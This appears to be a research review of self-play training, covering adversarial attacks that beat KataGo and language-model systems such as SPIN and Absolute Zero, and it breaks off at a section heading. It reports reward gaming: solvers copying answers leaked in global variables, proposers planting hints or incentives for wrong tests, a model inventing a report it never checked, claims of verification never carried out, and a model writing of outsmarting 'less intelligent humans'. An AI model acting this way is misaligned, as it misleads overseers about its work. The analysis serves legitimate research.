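The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the outcome. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. The modified program was nearly as strong as before in ordinary play, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used search. But the change created a new weakness in seki, a local standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. A player in a seki sometimes needs to pass, and the modified KataGo could not. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs. The near-even score against the original KataGo had not revealed this weakness.

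Repeating the attack on the modified KataGo also produced the cyclic adversary, which became the best-known result. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the ring's capture.

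The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than any human. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so that the value of the game is 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of games then averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game, so KataGo's exploitability would be at least 0.946. That is close to the 1.0 of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock.

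Yet the cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot represent these results because they rank all players in a single order.

The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

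Humans could use the strategy much more effectively. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs. *Beyond the Board*, a later summary from the same team, says that amateurs can win this way too.

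### Why self-play had not exposed the weakness

The attacked version of KataGo had trained on about 57 million self-play games. Many players had also used KataGo since its release in 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

One likely reason is that such rings rarely matter in normal games. A commenter in the online thread *Go has been un-solved* estimates that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. The commenter suggests that the network judges a group's safety with a simple method, passing counts of liberties (the empty points next to the group) from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would have done little to replace it with a more accurate method. It could fail on a closed ring, where a count can travel all the way round and the network can mistake it for new liberties. The commenter was only a little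 over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Self-play probably made the problem worse. Both players use the same network, so if it wrongly treats a ring as safe, neither copy is likely to attack one. The game then ends without exposing the mistake.

The adversary found the weakness by learning from wins and losses, the same outcome check used to train KataGo, but it played against KataGo instead of copies of itself. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and an earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits. A developer can run this kind of test before releasing a system, although it takes a lot of computation.

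### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way as the starting point for 0.08% of self-play games. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

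In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One defence, already in use, was to train KataGo on a growing set of prepared positions. To test it, they attacked versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained this way for longer.

Their own defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo.

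Researchers also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might lead it to evaluate groups of stones locally. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each system.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
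|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Arms race | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
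| Arms race | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves the rule forbade.

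During the arms race, KataGo with enough search usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But new versions of the cyclic attack kept working, even though the differences between them look minor to a human player and an amateur could easily defend against all of them. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, since the final network lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

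The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning against the arms-race network when that network searched more. But training the attackers of the defended KataGo networks in the table took only 5% to 26% as much computation as training their targets.

The researchers estimate that the vision transformer program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Its defeats rule out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Their experiment cannot confirm this, since the new program also learned by self-play. The cause could instead be something more general about neural networks. The researchers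 also cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two network types handled a set of cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that it might help to train against a varied population of opponents or to use methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but they did not test either approach.

### Comparison with perfect play

An adversary can show that a program makes serious mistakes, but not how often. In small games, a solver can check every move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp.

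Connect Four players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, along with everything below and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

The Chomp solver gives each position *s* a Grundy number,

$$g(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ can be reached in one move}\}$$

Here mex means the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. If $g(s) = 0$, the player to move loses against perfect play. From any other position, the winning moves are those that leave the opponent in a position where $g = 0$.

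The researchers trained standard programs by self-play and compared them with programs that had an auxiliary loss, an extra training term based on the solver's moves:

$$-\sum_{m} t_m \log p_m$$

The sum runs over the legal moves *m* in a position. The network gives each move the probability $p_m$, and the targets $t_m$ put nearly all the weight on the solver's best moves. With seven legal moves and one best move, that move gets 99.4% of the weight. This adds process supervision to the usual feedback on who won. The search and the rest of the self-play procedure stayed the same.

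In the table, an error is a move outside the solver's set of best moves. The full-game results cover 60 self-play games per program, spread over three training runs. The last column uses 34 to 56 positions reached by random legal moves.

| Game | Training | Errors in full games | Games without an error | Errors from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Standard | 21.5% | 0 of 60 | 41.1% |
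| Connect Four | Auxiliary loss | 15.1% | 0 of 60 | 23.2% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 39.1% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Auxiliary loss | 5.2% | 34 of 60 | 0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 52.6% | 0 of 60 | 60.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Auxiliary loss | 0% | 60 of 60 | 17.1% |

The Chomp errors are more serious than the Connect Four ones. The Chomp figures count only positions where a winning move exists, so every error turns a won position into a lost one. The Connect Four solver also ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some errors there don't change who should win.

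On both rectangular Chomp boards, the standard program made a losing first move in all 60 games. It did much better on square boards, and in the example games its winning moves all matched the solver's. On a square board, the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Rectangular boards have no similar mirroring strategy.

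The auxiliary loss helped most in Chomp, but even there it did not produce a perfect player. On the 10×11 board, the program made no errors in full games but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect games may never reach such positions, so the program learns less about them.

They also tested whether the network needed to see recent moves. Giving the standard Chomp program the last three board positions did not help, and on the 9×10 board it raised the error rate to 51.7%.

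The study also shows that a correct final result can be misleading about an earlier position. In the standard program's Connect Four games, the solver judged 814 positions to be lost for the player to move, but that player won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent also made mistakes. Self-play training would label those positions as wins. The auxiliary loss didn't fix this. With it, the player to move won from 17.4% of the positions the solver judged lost.

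These error rates are probably weak evidence about AlphaZero itself. The programs trained on only 7,000 self-play games for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games of Go. Kong and colleagues call the standard programs strong, but their main results measure agreement with the solver, not wins against outside opponents. The experiment does show that step-by-step feedback can correct errors that self-play leaves in place, but that feedback came from a program that could already play perfectly.

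### Reading the internals

No such solver exists for full chess, but researchers can look for signs of what a network has learned. McGrath and colleagues used probes, simple models trained to predict a chess concept from the network's internal values. The concepts included material (the balance of pieces), king safety and mobility. Many came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116.

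The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points during the network's training. For a numerical concept, the probe computed a weighted sum of a layer's 16,384 values. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of a probe given only the raw board, to find out what the network's processing had added.

Probes could predict many concepts more accurately from the network's internal values than from the board. Simple concepts became important earlier in training. At first the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became strong predictors of it only later. The researchers stress that probes find correlations, so a successful probe does not prove that the network uses a concept to choose moves.

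*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans might not already have. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal values for patterns linked to complex positions. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another AI system and a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested it was new. They then gave four top grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts to test whether people could understand and apply them.

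These studies show that self-play can produce knowledge that people can recognize and perhaps learn from. But neither study's main findings include a flaw that win rates had missed, and neither study was designed to find one. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games and concepts chosen in advance. A similar study of Go might well have missed the cyclic weakness, because rings of stones are rare in human games and nobody would have known to write a probe for them.

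Examining KataGo's internals helped once the weakness was known. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values on a cyclic position and on a nearly identical one in which a single stone broke the ring. The values were similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same parts, which suggests that the problem lies there. The researchers knew to compare these positions only because the adversary had already beaten KataGo.

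### What carries over to language models

Language models that train by self-play may well have similar blind spots. A model that competes with its own copies, or solves problems it has written, encounters only some of the situations it will face in use. It can keep improving against itself while a rare weakness remains, and training against one known exploit may not protect it from variants of that exploit. Developers can therefore learn more from an opponent trained to make the model fail than from further games against its earlier versions.

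An opponent that searches for weaknesses is much easier to train against a Go program than against a language model. Wang and colleagues could use the rules of Go as a complete and reliable measure of success, so every win against KataGo was evidence of a weakness. Someone attacking a language model needs an equally reliable way to tell when an answer is wrong. Otherwise the search may miss the same failures that the training check accepts. An equivalent of Kong and colleagues' solver is even harder to find, because no program can identify the best next step in most language tasks.

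The adversary that beat KataGo could only place stones or pass. An AI agent that plays through ordinary software may have other ways to win the same game.

*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring how AI agents game their tasks, includes chess and Go tasks. A language-model agent has sixty minutes and up to six resets to win from a favourable position. It can make moves, open files and send requests to other software. The designers intend to test the agent's own playing ability, although they don't explicitly prohibit help from a chess or Go engine. A win on the board looks the same whether the agent worked out the moves or got them from an engine. The designers have disabled web browsing and shell commands and keep the Go reference moves outside the files that the agent can see, precautions that AlphaZero didn't need.

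## Training reports: self-play fine-tuning and self-generated problems

A language model that trains by self-play needs a way to judge results, which the rules provide in Go. Developers have used reference answers, Python programs and majority votes among the model's own answers. In their reports, they mainly aim to show that benchmark scores rise, which they do. But some of the examples in these reports also show faulty outputs that the checks accepted.

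### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The method is meant to further improve a model that has already learned to imitate a set of good answers, using those same answers. Each round of training produces a new model that can distinguish those answers from the previous model's.

The same model does the distinguishing and the writing. Its score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

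$$f(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{p_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\theta_t}$ is the old model's probability of writing the answer, $p_{\theta}$ is the new model's, and *λ* is a positive constant. An answer scores above zero if the new model is more likely to write it than the old one was. If *y* is the reference answer and *y′* is the old model's answer, training minimizes

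$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\right)}\right)\right]$$

At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves the probability of the old model's answer, then with *λ* = 1 the loss falls to log 1.25, or about 0.22.

The SPIN loss does not depend on whether either answer is correct. It always treats the reference answer as the better one, even if that answer contains a mistake and the model's own answer does not. SPIN therefore trains the model to resemble a fixed set of texts, without a verifier to check outcomes.

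Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training can stop only when the model reproduces the distribution of the reference answers, assuming some setting of its parameters can do so. Once the distributions match, *y* and *y′* are interchangeable. Any change that widens the score gap in one pair then narrows it when the same two answers swap positions. Because the loss function is convex, the average loss cannot fall below log 2. If the distributions differ and *λ* is small enough, a model that matches the data has a lower loss than the current one.

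They also work out what an ideal round of training does:

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference data gives A 80% of the time. With *λ* = 2, a model that starts out giving A 50% of the time moves to 67% after one round and 74% after two, and continues towards 80%. It moves towards 80% at the same rate even if A is a popular misconception.

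In the experiments, the starting model had about 7 billion parameters and answered 50,000 prompts. The table shows percentage scores on three benchmarks and the average over six. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
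| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 58.14 |
| More imitation of the reference answers | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, first round | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, second round | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, third round | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, fourth round | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |

SPIN improved the model more than further imitation of the same data did. The SPIN model also scored higher than one trained on about 62,000 preference judgments from GPT-4, whose benchmark average was 61.31. The benchmarks have answer keys, so the rise in maths scores is evidence that the model gives more correct answers. But those keys weren't used in training, and a rise on GSM8K doesn't show that answers to other kinds of prompt became more accurate.

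The average gain shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Chen, Deng and colleagues suggest that the model had reached a limit. This may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds. In the final round they raised from 0.1 to 5 the setting that keeps a new model close to its predecessor. Both changes would make a small gain more likely, so the plateau is weak evidence that the model had matched its reference data.

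The reference answers in the experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators produced with OpenAI's models, although the paper describes the answers as human. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance, and in this case another language model's text largely set that limit.

Some of the printed answers show the difference between resembling a good answer and being accurate. One prompt concerned the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compared with its neighbours. The reference answer disclaimed access to the latest data and recommended official statistics. After three rounds, the model began with a similar disclaimer but cited a 2019 report by the consultancy PwC and gave an expected growth rate of 2.3% a year. The paper includes this among its examples of better responses, with no indication that anyone checked whether the report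 exists. The change looks better in another example, about how people in Southampton commute. An early version of the model gave exact percentages that the researchers suspected it had made up, and the version one round later left them out.

### Problems checked by Python

SPIN depends on reference answers, whereas Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero needs neither answers nor problems from people. Each problem is about a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* that the program returns. The proposer supplies parts of this triplet, and the solver has to recover whichever part is missing:

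- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction.** The solver sees several input–output pairs and a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits.

In one of the printed examples, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, and returns the pairs whose product equals the target. Given 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the target 10, it returns the pair (2, 5). In a deduction problem, the solver has to work out that pair.

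For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and one input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs (ten in the printed example). The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs, but its program has to work on the other half too. This should discourage the solver from writing a program that just lists the expected outputs.

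The process starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. From then on, the proposer receives up to six earlier examples and an instruction to write something different. Both roles train on their rewards, and the collection of problems grows as they train.

A proposed problem must pass several checks before it can enter training. These checks form a filter known as a data gate, which later experiments remove to measure its effect. Python first runs the program and rejects it if it crashes or returns nothing. A blocklist excludes certain modules, such as those for starting other processes or generating random numbers. Finally, Python runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because the answer key must stay the same. Two runs are a fairly weak test, since a program that gives an unusual output one time in ten would pass about four times in five.

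This setup has an advantage over SPIN because Python computes the output. The answer key to a deduction problem is therefore right by definition, however strange the program is. Python can also check abduction answers by running the program on whatever input the solver suggests. Induction leaves more room for error, since a program can match all the tested pairs and still differ from the original on other inputs.

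### What the rewards favour

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. To reward the proposer, Zhao and colleagues let the solver attempt the problem several times, eight in their experiments. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

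The formula favours the hardest problems that the solver solves at least once, although the researchers describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right in four earns only 0.5.

It also rewards problems the solver can only guess. Suppose a program has eight possible outputs and the solver picks one at random in each of eight attempts. There is a 34% chance that all eight guesses fail and the proposer gets nothing, but its average reward is still 0.53. A problem the solver can work out half the time earns the proposer slightly less, about 0.50. The solver also gets full reward for each lucky guess.

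The paper doesn't estimate how many rewarded answers were guesses, so it is unclear how often this happened. It does report that the two roles' rewards tended to move in opposite directions. On average, the proposer's programs were slightly more complex than the solver's programs that did the same thing. The researchers take this as a sign that the proposer often makes code more convoluted than necessary.

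### Gains on problems written by people

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks not used in training. For their 7-billion-parameter coding model, the coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and the maths score from 23.9 to 39.1, which raised the average of the two from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems averaged 48.6.

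The maths result matters most because the model practised only on short programs. A gain of 15 points in another subject would be hard to explain if the model had learned only tricks for passing its own problems. So self-play on checked problems probably taught skills that carry over, even if some rewards went to poor strategies.

The exact size of the gain is less certain. Two of the maths benchmarks come from the AIME competition and have only 30 problems each. On the 2024 edition, the rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means the model solved six problems instead of two. The main results also don't include a range across repeated training runs. Some scores fell. A general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters dropped from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, although its other coding scores rose.

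Gains depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, while the same model reached 20.5 after training on human maths problems. Among the coding models, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained more than 13.

Most of the improvement came without rewarding the proposer. In a separate comparison, the researchers asked the current model for problems but didn't reward it for writing good ones. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both roles were trained. Using all three kinds of problem was more important, since the model reached 43.3 with deduction alone.

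### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

The appendix prints several of the solver's responses in detail, and some reach the right answer by reasoning that doesn't support it.

In one deduction problem, a program checks whether a piece of text begins with "code". The input is "cookie", so the output is False. The Llama model generated a response in which a variable holds "codecandide", a string that appears nowhere in the problem. In the response, the test for "code" briefly succeeds, the program then outputs both True and False, and the final answer is False. That answer would earn full reward, though a random guess between the program's two possible outputs would be right half the time. Zhao and colleagues present the response as a sign that the model had become better at keeping track of a program's state.

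The solver makes a different kind of mistake on an induction problem. It has to write a program that sorts a list, multiplies each number by a weight that depends on its position, and adds up the results. Its program is correct, but in its reasoning it uses the wrong weights, suspects errors in the correct outputs it received, and changes two of them to wrong values. It then concludes that everything matches. According to the caption, the model goes through the examples and confirms that its program passes them all.

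After training, the researchers also informally tested the 14-billion-parameter coding model on a well-known logic puzzle about the sum and product of two numbers, rewritten as a program. The model gave the right pair, 4 and 13. Its response describes the pair as found through detailed analysis "or by running the code with different values", but contains neither. The puzzle's solution is widely available, so the model may have memorised it. The researchers nevertheless write that the model analysed the constraints, identified a candidate and verified it.

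In the printed response to another deduction problem, the model correctly follows a program through seven steps of updating a list of counts. A few selected examples aren't enough to establish how common sound or poor reasoning was. Measuring that would take an audit like the one by Uesato and colleagues, in which people marked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

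Python checks caught programs that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs. But several failures that Zhao and colleagues describe involved valid programs with correct answer keys, which would pass these checks.

One attempt to make problems harder required the proposer to write each new program *f* so that it used an existing program *g*. The model often wrote an *f* that simply returned the output of *g*, which met the requirement without adding any difficulty. The researchers suggested a check that would penalize such programs, but they saw little benefit from the more complicated setup and dropped it.

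A more serious problem was that some programs leaked information about the answer through their global variables, which are values defined outside the main function. This was especially common in problems where the solver had to find an input. A solver could pass the check by copying the answer from such a variable instead of working it out.

The researchers wrote a procedure to remove global variables, but performance on the self-play problems fell noticeably, so they left the variables in. They suggest that changing the proposer's programs after it wrote them kept it from learning properly. They also argue that a solver may benefit from reasoning about a problem even if it can see the answer.

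Both explanations are possible, but a simpler one is that the solver had been using the leaked answers. Removing them would then lower its score on those problems even if its skill stayed the same. A fairer test would compare the two versions on outside benchmarks, or count how often the solver's answer matched a leaked value.

Proposers often used code comments to explain what a program did, and removing the comments caused a significant drop in performance. The researchers suggest that comments were the proposer's only way to send the solver a message, and that hints made some otherwise impossible problems solvable. Hints can help the solver learn, but Python ignores comments, so the check can't distinguish a comment that explains a difficult step from one that states the output.

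### The "uh-oh moment"

The best-known example from Absolute Zero is an aim the model stated, not a wrong answer. At training step 132, the model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function and that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and cite it as a reason for continued oversight.

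The model almost certainly wrote this as the proposer in a deduction task, though the caption doesn't identify its role. The passage describes a function whose output is hard to deduce from its input, and the instructions for that role use nearly the same words. They call for a program that requires deep reasoning to "deduce the output from the input" and describe the result as an IQ test for a "test subject".

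The passage is less alarming when read alongside those instructions. The developers had asked for a puzzle that would be difficult for someone else, and the model's output restated this in dramatic language. However, the model added the reference to less intelligent humans, which nothing in the task called for.

One passage shows that a model trained this way can produce such text, which the reward does not discourage. The passage can't establish that the model had a lasting goal of outsmarting people, or that self-play caused the wording. The paper mentions several concerning passages but doesn't report how often they occurred. To test whether training was responsible, researchers could give the original and trained Llama models the same prompt many times and compare how often such language appears.

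### Majority votes instead of a verifier

Python can't check the answers to most questions people might ask a model. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without an outside check. Their proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. The solver answers it four times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.

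The proposer receives a reward of 1 if some but not all of the four answers agree. It receives 0 if all four are the same, which suggests that the question was too easy, or if all four differ, which suggests that it was too hard.

The researchers considered asking the proposer for an answer key, but saw no reason to trust the proposer more than the solver, since both roles use the same model. A vote among the model's answers is better than a single answer if its mistakes are scattered. If 40% of the answers are correct and the rest are all different, the correct answer will usually win. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote and is used as the answer key.

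Suppose the solver is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Among four attempts, the wrong answer wins outright 48% of the time and the right one only 18%, and the rest are ties. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins more often in later rounds.

The proposer's reward doesn't help. In this example the proposer is rewarded 84% of the time, and it would be rewarded just as often if the solver were right 60% of the time. It earns much less on a question that the solver gets right 95% of the time, because all four answers then usually agree. The proposer therefore has an incentive to write questions that produce close votes, which are often the least reliable.

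In one of the paper's examples, the proposer wrote the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 training steps. The solver divided 384 by 104, got roughly 3.69, dropped the decimal part and answered 235. The correct value is about 235.7. If most of the other attempts also dropped the decimal part, 235 became the answer key. The paper includes the example to show that the problems were becoming more challenging, and it doesn't report the result of the vote.

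Even so, scores improved on test problems with known answers. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded the solver just for putting its answer in the right format.

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

In multiplication, the vote accounted for most of the gain. One would expect voting to work well there, because the model was usually right to begin with. On linear equations, the format reward alone produced more than two thirds of the improvement.

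These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. For each run, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know which point to choose. Reporting only the best point would also hide a later decline, which is the main danger if a model is reinforcing its own mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't correct errors the model makes consistently. But they don't report how often the majority answer was right, or whether that changed during training.

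### Tests written by the proposer

For programming problems, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues replaced the vote with tests. The proposer writes a problem and five test cases, each with an expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer receives a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all.

This looks similar to Absolute Zero, but here the proposer writes the expected output itself and may get it wrong, whereas Absolute Zero calculates it by running a program in Python.

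The reward can encourage such errors. If all five tests are right, a correct program from the solver passes them all and the proposer earns nothing. If one expected output is wrong, the same program passes only four tests, so the solver loses a fifth of its reward and the proposer earns 1. A proposer could therefore raise its reward by writing one bad test in every set. The report gives no sign that this happened, but it gives no error rate for the tests.

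Accuracy on 123 programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site, rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, a gain of about nine problems. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 23.1% to 38.2%. The tests for these problems did not come from the proposer, so at least some of the model's practice was useful. Most of the proposer's tests may have been right, or practice with imperfect tests may still help.

When the researchers generated 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance and asked for a wide range of difficulty, the problems were less diverse than those the proposer wrote during training, and the solver learned less. They also acknowledge that nothing in the system checks whether a question is reasonable, safe or relevant.

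### Adding outside information

R-Zero, another system from 2025, also has a model produce both questions and answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls this approach "ungrounded", in contrast to Absolute Zero, where Python provides an outside check. It proposes a variant, R-Few, that gives the proposer a few human-written examples. A filter then selects problems of medium difficulty from both the model's questions and a set of human ones.

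Human-written problems can keep training closer to what people want the model to learn. The difficulty filter is less helpful for checking correctness because it relies on how often the solver succeeds, and a question with a wrong answer key can easily have a medium success rate. If half the solver's answers match the wrong key, the question has the same success rate as a good one that the solver gets right half the time.

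Questions can also be based on documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes SPICE, a system that retrieves passages from a large collection and builds problems whose answers depend on them. The passages supply information the model didn't make up, but something still has to determine whether an answer follows from them. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can reliably verify complete proofs.

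*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer and solver roles to agents that answer questions by searching for information. Both roles improved substantially in the first round of training. In the second, the average gains for the two sizes of solver were 4.93% and 1.64%. After that, the results depended on model size. The paper reports technical limits on how long such a system can keep improving.

Benchmark scores can show that progress has stopped, but not why. The proposer may be generating similar questions repeatedly, the answer keys may be getting worse, or the model may have learned as much as it can from this kind of practice. Each cause needs a different remedy. To tell them apart, someone has to examine a sample of the questions and check their answers independently, preferably at several points during training.

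*LongZero* (October 2026), a paper on training models to reason over long texts without human data, notes that researchers have extended self-generated tasks to games and agents. It describes the tasks as verified by code execution in Absolute Zero, by a "co-evolving challenger and solver" in R-Zero, and by self-play from a topic prompt in the system of Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues. Of these, only code execution checks answers from outside the model, since a challenger and a solver can agree on a wrong answer.

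## Controlled experiments: weakening the outcome check

Training reports can't show how much harm a weak check does, because developers usually train with a single check and report the resulting scores. Four studies from 2026 changed the check, or what it rewarded, and kept the rest of training the same. Two used self-play and two used fixed problems. The researchers could work out the right answers throughout, so they could see when reward and correctness diverged.

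### Removing the data gate

Absolute Zero uses a data gate to keep unsuitable programs out of training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the output of short Python programs it had written itself. With the gate on, a program entered training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the system could parse was added to training.

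They also varied the rewards for both roles:

- **Solver.** The solver writes 16 answers to each problem. A grounded reward pays 1 for every answer that matches the program's true output. A self-consistency reward ignores the true output and pays each answer the share of the 16 that agree with it, so an answer that appears 12 times earns 0.75.
- **Proposer.** The proposer earns more the less often the solver succeeds. For a grounded proposer, success means matching the true output. For an ungrounded one, it means matching the output that the proposer claimed when it wrote the problem.

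The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language because the model had already seen a lot of Python and because some Python programs print different things on different runs. The small language has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and every valid expression in it outputs exactly one whole number.

The table shows final accuracy on test problems for the seven combinations they ran.

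| Data gate | Proposer reward | Solver reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
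| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all three gated runs learned, and all four ungated runs ended with scores far below the untrained model's. The ungated models also got worse at two related tasks, predicting inputs and writing code.

With the gate on, rewarding the solver for agreement worked almost as well as rewarding it for correct answers. As long as the problems had definite answers, the solver improved even though its reward did not depend on the right answer. But the gate tests only the problem, so it would still admit a program that leaks its answer through a global variable, as some of Zhao and colleagues' programs did.

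### How the ungated runs failed

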